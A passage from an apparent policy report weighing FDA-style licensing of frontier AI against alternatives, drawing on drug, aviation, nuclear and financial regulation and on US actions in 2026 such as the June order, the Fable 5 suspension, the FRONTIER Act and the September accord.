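They compare the alarm about AI with the alarm about synthetic biology in 2010, when people feared that amateurs would soon make new germs at home. The predicted disasters did not happen. The comparison looks weaker now than it did in 2023, at least for cyberattacks. Even David Sacks, a leading opponent of licensing who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, described Anthropic's Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

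### Why a regulator may wait too long

FDA officials have a reason to delay drugs too much. If they approve a drug that kills people, reporters can find the victims and Congress can question the officials, but nobody can say which patients died for lack of a drug that was delayed. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 sequel to Thierer and Chilson's post, calls these unseen victims an "invisible graveyard". Its main example is beta blockers, a common treatment for high blood pressure. The FDA approved the first one, propranolol, three years after Europeans could buy it, and took years longer to approve it for blood pressure. The article cites estimates of thousands of deaths a year from such delays.

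Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new AI model would prevent 100 deaths a month, but has a 5 per cent chance of containing a flaw that would kill 500 people. Another month of testing would find the flaw. Waiting that month would lead to 100 deaths and prevent 0.05 × 500 = 25 on average, so the regulator should allow the release. But suppose the public blames the regulator for every death the model causes and for only a tenth of the deaths that delay causes. The regulator would then expect blame for 25 deaths if it allows the release and 10 if it waits, so it waits.

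People complain about delay when they know what they are missing. In 1988, more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA to demand experimental treatments. AI developers would know which product the regulator was holding back, and they can afford lobbyists, so an AI regulator might be less cautious than the FDA.

A new agency without clear standards might refuse almost everything. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, made this criticism of the administration's informal reviews in *What Should Be Done* (2026). He wrote that not even the administration knew what would make a powerful model safe enough for general release, and he predicted that officials would keep saying no until they had a standard.

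### What studies of drug approval found

The classic study of regulatory delay, economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), examined the 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs worked. Companies had introduced about 42 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman used data from before the law to predict how many would have appeared without it, and found that the law explained essentially the whole fall. After subtracting what consumers saved by not buying useless drugs, he estimated that the law left them with a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their drug spending.

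His estimate depends on the assumption that the old pattern would have continued, but critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had peaked around 1959 and was already falling. A count of new drugs also gives a minor variation on an old medicine the same weight as a breakthrough. Alexander Schmidt, the head of the FDA, told the Senate in 1974 that the flow of truly important drugs had stayed fairly stable.

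Comparing the United States with Britain, which did not yet require the same proof of effectiveness, helps to separate the law's effect from other causes. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the same scientific difficulties affected both countries, American rules might account for roughly a doubling of the research cost of each new drug, a large effect but much less than the whole decline.

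William Wardell (1973) also compared the two countries and did much to publicize the "drug lag." Of the drugs he studied from 1962 to 1971, 77 had reached only Britain and 21 only the United States. Getting a drug sooner is not always a benefit. Practolol, another beta blocker, never reached the American market, but it went on sale in Britain in 1970 and damaged some patients' eyes before its maker withdrew it from general use.

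In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Guha and colleagues cite a median review time of 2.8 years for 1986 to 1992. By 2018 it was 10.1 months for standard applications, though some of the time saved may have come from accepting weaker evidence. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access under the new system saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated the most harm the system could have done, using the drugs that companies submitted under it and later withdrew for safety reasons. Even on extreme assumptions, those drugs caused the loss of about 56,000 years of life.

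Review deadlines may also have made approvals less safe. Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that FDA approvals bunched just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then later had more safety problems, such as withdrawals and severe warnings. Reviewers may have rushed, but difficult drugs may also take longer to review and be more dangerous, so the pattern does not prove that the deadlines caused the harm.

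The most useful result for AI is that Congress shortened reviews without giving up the FDA's veto. Delay depends partly on staff, money and deadlines, which lawmakers can change. But ten months would still be a very long review for AI, since *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* puts the typical life of a model at 10 to 15 months. None of these studies can show how many harmful AI models a regulator would stop, because the economists could count deaths and withdrawn drugs, and there is no similar record for frontier models.

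### Delaying a tool with many uses

A general-purpose model can help read scans, search for new drugs, detect fraud and find security flaws, and the 2026 sequel argues that holding it back could slow progress across the entire economy. On this view, delaying one model could do more damage than delaying one drug, which treats only one or a few conditions.

Patients with an untreatable disease have nothing to take while they wait for a drug, but people waiting for a new AI model can keep using the old one, so they lose only the improvement. Suppose each month's best model is worth $1 billion a month more to its users than the previous month's. A six-month review of every model would keep users six months behind and cost them $6 billion a month. A two-month review would cost them $2 billion a month. The faster AI improves, the more each month of review costs.

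A developer can reduce this drawback by giving some people early access. Anthropic first offered Mythos to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, so that they could strengthen their defences. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, treats the episode as evidence against a mandate, because Anthropic found the danger and held the model back without being ordered to. He expects reputation, commercial interest and lawsuits to make other companies careful too. One company's restraint is limited evidence that others will be careful, since a rule matters most for developers that would not be careful without it.

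Approval can be slow when an agency judges each use separately. *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (RealClearHealth, 2026) reports that Harrison.ai sells software abroad that can identify 124 findings on chest X-rays, but that the FDA has authorised it for only five. These figures do not show how accurate the software is on the other 119. A regulator could not approve a chatbot's uses one at a time, so it would have to judge the model as a whole.

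In August 2026 Sacks said that Amodei's proposals would create a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would have to wait in line for a test, while China would not impose the same delay on its own companies. He called the idea a new name for an FDA for AI and said that the FDA and FAA take years to approve new products, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

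Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that most people support licensing drivers. San Francisco regulates restaurants strictly and still has more than 3,000 restaurants. But a restaurant with its permits can usually keep serving the same food for years, so these examples provide little evidence about an industry that replaces its main product every few months.

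The size of the backlog would depend on whether the agency had to review every update or only new models. A well-staffed agency might keep up with new models, since only a few companies train frontier models, whereas the DMV serves millions of drivers. But it almost certainly couldn't review every update, because developers change their systems every week or even every day, as Thierer and Chilson note.

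Delay may also fail to reduce the danger. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted by Encode, says many of the most worrying risks come from how developers use models inside their own companies. Delaying a release does not reduce those risks, and it lengthens the time in which only the developer can study the model. A regulator could also inspect internal use, but it would need wider powers than the FDA has over the sale of a drug.

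### How much regulation added to the cost of reactors

Opponents of licensing often cite nuclear power as an industry that regulation crippled. Some supporters of AI regulation partly agree. A Noema article calling for an FDA for AI describes the rules that followed the Chernobyl disaster as "excessively strict" and says they helped limit a very safe source of energy.

In *Power Plant Cost Escalation*, Charles Komanoff (1981) compared American nuclear plants completed in the 1970s and found that their real cost per unit of capacity more than doubled between 1971 and 1978. He attributed much of the increase to new safety requirements that regulators added as the number of plants grew.

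*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes more than half of the increase in nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which is meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of the rise. Workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. These categories overlap, since a new rule can lower measured productivity by forcing builders to redo finished work.

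*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States but much more slowly in many other countries, which had their own licensing systems, and in South Korea they fell. Licensing therefore does not inevitably make reactors more expensive. But the study left out interest on loans during construction, the cost that a slow regulator increases most.

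Frontier models differ too much from construction projects for these percentages to predict what an AI licence would cost. But if an agency added requirements during training, as *Certified Safe* would allow, a developer might have to repeat expensive work, as reactor builders did.

### Capture and political favour

Anyone who can influence a regulator's power to refuse permission can benefit from it. Thierer and Chilson think capture is most likely when an agency regulates a single industry, because the agency and the established companies both prefer to avoid disruption. They expect leading developers to help write the first rules and to choose ones that are costly for their rivals. Guha and colleagues cite research on American health care that linked lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state would license other health workers. The same research also includes a study that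 found better care after states licensed midwives, so licensing can benefit both a profession and the public.

The AI Now Institute warns that an agency's funding can also leave it beholden to the industry it regulates. The money that shortened the FDA's reviews, for example, came from fees paid by the companies under review. An AI agency funded by a handful of developers would depend even more on each of them.

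Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by frightening people. According to Kahn, Amodei answered in August that his company tries to write proposals that slow frontier developers and exempt smaller ones. But exempting small companies does not rule out capture, because large developers could accept the cost of a regulator and later persuade it to be lenient.

A second danger is that politicians, rather than companies, will control the agency. A developer cannot earn money from a model while waiting for permission, so a government could demand concessions that have little to do with safety. The James Madison Institute fears that demands first made for the public good might eventually limit speech. Sacks made a similar prediction after Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. In Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan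 Yet* (2026), he says regulators would hold back models until developers addressed their concerns about disinformation.

That goes well beyond the main proposals for frontier models. Anthropic's proposal, for example, covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But officials may apply a law beyond its stated purpose. In June, the administration that Sacks had served used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline, and he defended the action.

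Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, draws a different lesson from that episode. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, he opposes an FDA for AI because it would invite capture and political punishment, but he thinks an informal system can be worse. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds under powers defined by Congress, and companies can challenge its decisions, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private with no published standard to meet. His argument suggests that political discretion can enter AI even without a licensing law, since officials may use other powers in a crisis.

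The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October. It would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, but only if a judge agreed. Senators from both parties were negotiating a different version, in which the government could block a model first and the company could then challenge the decision. Under the senators' version, the model might stay off the market while the company sued, so officials would have far more leverage even if they were likely to lose in court.

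### Industries that grew under approval

Supporters of approval reply that safety rules can help an industry grow, and their best example is American aviation. In 1926 Congress required federal licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft. Much of the industry had asked for the law because it believed that few people would fly until it was safer. American airlines carried a few thousand passengers that year and now carry hundreds of millions annually.

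Aviation shows that an industry can grow rapidly under certification. It doesn't show that certification caused the growth, because aircraft also became faster, cheaper and more comfortable. It also doesn't show how much sooner better aircraft might have arrived under lighter rules. Nuclear power also needed government permission, and its history was very different.

The case for requiring approval of medicines is that patients and doctors cannot easily tell a good drug from a useless one, so an honest company benefits when a trusted agency tests every company's claims. After the 1962 law, the FDA reviewed drugs it had earlier approved on safety alone, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of them for years, which suggests that experience and competition were not enough to remove them.

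Approval would probably do less for a chatbot's sales than for a drug's, because people can judge for themselves whether a chatbot writes good code or useful letters, though not whether it would help a stranger make a weapon. Amodei describes the public's dislike of AI as "a crisis of trust", and a credible outside judgement might reduce it. Lyons doubts that any such judgement would deserve to be believed, because even developers with full access to their models cannot predict or remove all the models' failures. Licensing may also fail to win trust, since many Americans did not trust commercial nuclear reactors even though every one in the United States had a licence.

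## Voluntary review and industry-funded bodies as alternatives

In May 2026 the Trump administration seemed ready to copy the FDA. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business on 6 May that a planned government review would treat new AI models "just like an FDA drug". Within a month President Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing. Over the rest of the year his officials set up a voluntary review, used export controls to force two models off the market, and got six companies to promise to hire outside auditors. Members of Congress and AI companies also proposed private bodies that would do much of a regulator's work.

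### The order of 2 June

Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played down Hassett's comparison (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). The draft order proposed a voluntary scheme that would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch. One clause said that the order did not authorise mandatory licensing.

Trump still called off the signing on 21 May, after the White House had invited the executives. He said he did not want to endanger the country's lead over China and that the order "could have been a blocker". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and David Sacks had each spoken to him in the hours before, according to the Washington Post reporting that Görgen cites. Sacks feared that voluntary reviews might become mandatory.

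Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. It cut the 90-day period to 30 days, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the commerce secretary to the officials involved, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The signed text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

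- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- help choose those partners, who would use the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order sets no pass mark and no penalty for a model with alarming results, but it gives the government time to respond. It also tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The arrangement works more like an early warning system than like drug approval. That suits cyberattacks, because defenders can repair their software before attackers get hold of the model. It would do little against a biological weapon, which can't be stopped with a software patch, and the order's tests do not cover biology.

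*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but with "significant institutional architecture" in its classified tests and review period. Sacks's fear was reasonable, because once the government has testers, a threshold and a timetable, Congress would need only a short law to make the review compulsory.

The order's ban on licensing is also narrow. It says only that the section on frontier models does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the administration used one of those powers within weeks.

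### The suspension of Fable 5

In June Anthropic decided to widen access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The administration responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic said the ban was so complicated to enforce that it had to shut the models down for everybody. Fable 5 was off the market for about 18 days and returned with new guardrails that limit what it can do and route more requests to weaker models.

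Londoño, in an article for the Cato Institute opposing the action, reports that another private organisation had told the government about a jailbreak of Fable. If the report was right, officials had a serious reason to act, because foreign hackers might have used one of the strongest models on the market to attack American networks, and the June order gave the government no way to stop them. A regulator that had to hold hearings first might have acted too late.

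Cato argues that this was worse than an FDA, mostly because the government did not have to publish its evidence. It gave its justification verbally, without a report of any expert evaluation. The industry had no reason to expect export controls, because the White House had never mentioned them as a way to regulate models, and the public learned of the jailbreak from the press. An agency created by Congress would have had to give its reasons in public.

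The article also claims that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable episode is poor evidence for this, because Anthropic said it had worked with officials to test the model and had received assurances that it was safe. The episode instead suggests that a developer can cooperate fully and still lose its product, which is worse for a voluntary system because developers then gain less by cooperating.

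OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly because the White House asked it to. A request has no legal force, but a company that knows what happened to Fable has good reason to agree. Neither the Fable case nor this one required a licensing statute.

### A rulebook that nobody may read

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House. The companies agreed to it, but officials do not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together its main terms from people familiar with the discussions and from other reports.

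The framework apparently covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, though one of Nolan's sources said it doesn't clearly define either phrase. A developer can hand over a nearly finished model up to 30 days before release, and a group of officials from several agencies reviews it. During the review, the model stays in a secure environment that logs who uses it, and the developer's own employees have limited access. This limit on employees is stricter than the main FDA-style proposals, most of which would let a company keep using an unapproved model internally.

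Open-weight models appear to be exempt, including the Chinese models that worry US officials most, though no voluntary American review could do much about those. Smaller American developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government seems to have approved.

People who otherwise disagree about AI regulation criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer, a critic of licensing at R Street, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Görgen had objected in May to using the NSA as the tester. The FDA consults the public on its rules and must defend its decisions in court, but intelligence agencies keep their work secret by default and answer mainly to congressional committees.

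Officials have good reason to keep the cyber tests secret, because developers could train their models to do well on published tests and attackers might learn something from them. These reasons do not apply to the definition of a covered model, the length of the review or what happens afterwards. The NRC similarly keeps plants' security plans confidential but publishes its licensing rules.

### FINRA and an industry body for AI

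A private body might avoid both the secrecy of the NSA and the slowness of a new agency. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and fees from the roughly 3,000 members provide most of FINRA's income. FINRA writes rules of conduct, sets the examinations that brokers must pass and inspects firms. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and an expelled firm has to stop dealing with the public.

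A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees FINRA. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm until the SEC has had a chance to review the decision.

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. It would review frontier models up to 30 days before release, and developers would take part voluntarily at first. Three days later, news reports described a broadly similar plan from Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, whose department already ran the clearinghouse under the June order.

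An industry body could pay salaries closer to those at AI companies and rewrite its tests without waiting for Congress. But Hassabis wanted a review of each new product, and FINRA is a weaker precedent for that than the FDA. FINRA mainly supervises firms and the people who work for them, and seldom decides whether a particular investment may go on sale. An AI body modeled on FINRA would inspect how a developer tests and secures its models, and would spend less time on any single model.

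FINRA's power also comes from compulsory membership. A developer that left a voluntary AI body would lose some reputation but could keep selling. If six developers shared the body's costs equally, each departure would remove a sixth of its budget, so the staff would have a strong reason not to upset any of them. No broker has that much influence over FINRA. If the AI body later became compulsory, it would need an agency like the SEC to approve its rules and hear appeals. Congress would have to create that agency or give the job to an existing one, so the plan would only postpone the argument about a new regulator.

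FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through an investment advisory business that FINRA did not regulate. A body that reviewed only AI models about to go on sale would similarly miss models used internally.

### Licensed verification organisations

In July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed licensing AI testers instead of AI models. Their bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The strictest duties would fall on developers that in the previous three years earned more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new under secretary at the Commerce Department.

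To get a licence, the organisation would have to prove that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and methods. It could then demand the developer's unredacted records and question its staff. The process would run as follows:

1. At least every six months, the organisation sends a report to the developer and the under secretary at the same moment, so the developer cannot get an awkward finding changed first.
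2. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will correct any problems.
3. Within another seven days, the organisation gives its opinion on whether those corrections are enough.
4. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the organisation must send a further report within seven days.
5. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

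These duties cover both models on sale and models that only the developer's own staff use. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The organisation has to judge whether the developer has reduced a model's risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. This resembles the FDA's test, but a general-purpose model has far more benefits to count than a drug. In an invented example, a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and have a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion, so the model would pass easily. Many people would not accept a 1 per cent chance of such a disaster however large the benefits, and under the NRC's safety goals the value of a reactor's electricity could not justify a high risk. The bill leaves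 the under secretary to set minimum requirements, which could be stricter than this test in practice.

A verification organisation can report, recommend and refer, but it cannot block a release, and the developer may sell the model in the meantime. Still, an organisation that is lenient risks losing its licence. The under secretary must revoke the licence if models the organisation verified turn out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The threat of a lawsuit adds little pressure, because the bill protects a licensed organisation from nearly all claims over a catastrophe.

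Under the revenue condition, a laboratory that had spent $20 billion but sold almost nothing would not need a verification organisation, however capable its models were. It would still be subject to the most powerful part of the bill, which covers every developer of a frontier model.

Under that part, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, sale or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing within the department, but courts could intervene before a final order only on constitutional grounds. Final orders would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew them on fresh findings. Violating an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

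The secretary could therefore keep a model off the market for longer than the 18 days Fable 5 was gone, without having to convince a judge. But developers would get written reasons, a hearing and an end date for the order. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other method.

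This seems to respond directly to the Fable episode, but might not have prevented it. The clause applies only if imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the government's reason. Officials could say they were restricting a model to protect American technology from foreign rivals, and a court would have to decide whether to believe them.

The bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on developers about risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. California and New York have taken this approach.

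OpenAI had published its own plan on 2 June, the day Trump signed the order. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines the plan provision by provision. Like Anthropic's framework, OpenAI's relies on an evaluator that cannot block a release. The three plans agree that outsiders should examine frontier models but not make the final decision, and two of the plans come from companies that would have to obey it.

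### The September accord

Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. (An order signed the same day told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous capabilities, including cyber, biological and chemical ones, and for attempts to get into other systems.
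- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board oversees both sets of reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no supervising agency. It also doesn't name the auditors or specify what they should test, so an auditor could confirm that a company follows its own procedures without assessing whether those procedures make its models safe.

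The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* mostly welcomes this approach. Companies can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. The Federal Trade Commission may be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise, which would give the accord some force, though a company could protect itself by promising little. Cato's main complaint is that the accord does not explain when the government may intervene or which powers it may use, so a company could satisfy all four requirements and still suffer what happened to Anthropic in June.

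Desai (2026), the chief executive of an audit firm, raises a different problem in *Schellman CEO*, which is who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain business if auditors had to be accredited, but the question is still a good one because developers may pick a lenient auditor, as Anthropic admits.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Congress has not given the task force power to license or block anything.

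Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December to agree on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls. They will therefore choose their auditors up to a month before they settle what the auditors will check. Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord's measures may later become law. If they do, the standards that the companies write this winter will probably be the starting point.

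### Who pays, who tests and who can refuse

The FDA appears in the table for comparison. The FINRA-style body is the voluntary version that Hassabis proposed to start with.

| Design | Who pays | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | The company pays for trials and review fees | The company, and the FDA checks the results | The FDA |
| June order | The government | The NSA and other agencies | Nobody, under the order itself |
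| FINRA-style body | Developers | The body's staff | Nobody, while it is voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer | The developer and a licensed organisation | The secretary of commerce, in an emergency |
| September accord | The developer | The developer and an auditor it chooses | The developer |

Having companies pay for their own examination can work. Drug companies pay for FDA reviews, and the FDA still refuses some of their drugs. Problems arise when the company can also choose its examiner. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and by restricting the other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit. The House of Representatives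 bill has an equivalent in the under secretary's power to revoke licences, but the accord has none.

Financial auditors also check companies against accounting standards written by a separate board. The law professor Stavros Gadinis has argued for a standards board for AI. Its standards could fill a gap in the accord, since two auditors using them should reach similar conclusions about the same company. The board could more easily begin with procedures, such as how long testers must have with a model and which results a developer must disclose. Setting a common limit on how dangerous a model may be would take much longer, because AI testers still have no agreed unit of measurement, as accountants had with dollars.

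A standards board would not help with a developer that refuses to take part. The think tank Third Way has argued for mandatory vetting, and the case for it is strongest with such developers. A company in financial trouble or behind its rivals has the most to gain by skipping a voluntary review. In 2026 this was still a limited problem in the United States, since the six signatories of the accord included most of the leading developers. It would become serious if a developer withdrew just before releasing a model that the others thought too dangerous.

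Making the review mandatory would not by itself give the government the FDA's power to keep a product off the market. Congress could require every developer to hand over its models for 30 days and still let it release them afterward, whatever the testers found. To create that power, Congress would have to decide who may block a release and on what evidence.

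## What would be approved, and at what stage

A law that lets a regulator block a model has to define what counts as a model. The FDA approves a molecule for a stated use, and the FAA approves an aircraft design. The NRC licenses one plant at one site, and the FCC licenses a frequency or certifies a type of radio device. All of these change slowly, but AI developers change their products every week, and their own staff often use a new model before customers can. Congress would have to decide which changes need new approval, and whether developers need approval to train a model, to use it internally or only to release it.

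### Candidates for the regulated unit

The regulated unit is what a permission applies to. A molecule is a good regulated unit because chemists can identify it exactly and every patient takes the same thing. AI has no settled equivalent, but there are at least five candidates.

The trained weights are the closest thing to a drug's molecule, and a computer can quickly check whether two sets are identical. But developers and customers also add scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools or work through a long task. Scaffolding can change the risk while the weights stay the same, as Carpenter and Ezell point out. Fine-tuning, which is extra training on a smaller set of examples, does change the weights. It may give the model a new skill, weaken its refusals or just make it more polite. If a permission covered only one exact set of weights, a developer would need a new review after fine-tuning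 a model to be more polite, but not after adding powerful scaffolding.

A regulator could approve a numbered version instead, but developers choose the numbers and could present a big upgrade as a small one. Conversely, Carpenter and Ezell suggest that a newly trained model might not need to count as new if it has the same architecture and data as an existing one.

Approving the whole system, meaning the model together with its tools and safeguards, would come closest to judging the real danger, because the system is what people use. But the developer often builds only part of it, since a company that buys access to a model may add its own tools and monitoring. Carpenter and Ezell think regulators may want to approve what these companies do as well as, or instead of, what the developer does. However, these companies could not test the model as well as the developer could, because they usually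 have less money and expertise and cannot see the model's confidential details.

A regulator could also approve the developer, as the FAA certifies an airline. The developer could then update its models without seeking approval each time. That suits a product that changes quickly, but the regulator would be judging how the company works, and even a careful company can train a model with abilities it did not expect.

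The last candidate is the training run. Frontier training runs are few and very large, so a regulator could keep count of them. But permission for a run would not cover anything people do to the model afterwards.

The choice of unit also affects how much the regulator can learn. The FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients because they took the same molecule. If a thousand customers each run their own fine-tuned copy of a model, an accident with one copy may reveal a flaw that all the copies share or one that only that copy has.

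The whole system looks like the best unit for judging danger, but it also changes more often than any other unit, so a regulator could use it only with a good rule about changes. All four agencies have had to write such a rule.

### What the agencies let companies change

A drug company must tell the FDA about every change to the conditions of an approval, but it does not always have to wait for an answer. The procedure depends on how likely the change is to make the drug worse, according to *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application) in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

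- If the potential for harm is substantial, as with a new formulation, the company submits a supplement to its application and waits for approval.
- If the potential is moderate, the company gives notice and can sell the changed drug 30 days later, unless the FDA decides that the change needs approval or that information is missing.
- If the potential is minimal, the company describes the change in its next annual report.

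A company that learns of a new side effect can usually strengthen the warnings on a drug's label as soon as the FDA receives the supplement, without waiting for approval. A company can also agree with the FDA in advance on the tests for a certain kind of manufacturing change. If the drug passes those tests, the change may need less scrutiny.

The FDA has taken this idea of advance agreement furthest for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer applying to sell such a device can include a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their effects. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, the manufacturer does not have to submit a supplemental application for a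 change consistent with an approved plan. Other changes may still need a new submission, and the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

Suppose a company sells software that detects skin cancer in photographs. The company's plan might let it retrain the software on pictures from new cameras, as long as the software still found 95 per cent of the cancers in a fixed set of test images. The company could not use that plan to start diagnosing eye disease.

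For aircraft, the FAA says the holder of a type certificate has to classify each change to the design as minor or major. The eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. Minor changes can be approved under a method the FAA accepts, before the FAA sees the data. For a major change, the manufacturer has to show the FAA that the change and the areas it affects meet the rules. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate, under the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*.

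Other companies modify aircraft too, for example by converting old airliners to carry cargo. Under the eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, a company that makes a major change to someone else's design needs a supplemental certificate. This consists of the original type certificate and the FAA's approval of the change, so the FAA does not have to judge the whole aircraft again.

Such a system gives manufacturers a reason to keep altering an old design, because a new design has to meet the latest standards. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* tightened the rules in 2000, when manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and repeatedly changing approved ones. In a 2013 notice with the same title, the FAA explained that small changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original aircraft. A significant change now generally has to meet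 current standards, and the FAA considers it together with all relevant earlier changes. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. Manufacturers still extended old designs under the rule. For example, the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX as a changed version of an aircraft it first certified in 1967.

The NRC lets the operator of a reactor judge many changes for itself. The rule, known as 50.59, appears in the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*. The operator must ask for a licence amendment if the change affects the technical specifications in its licence, or if it would:

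- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident that the plant's safety analysis already covers
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in important equipment
- make a new type of accident possible, or a malfunction with a new kind of result
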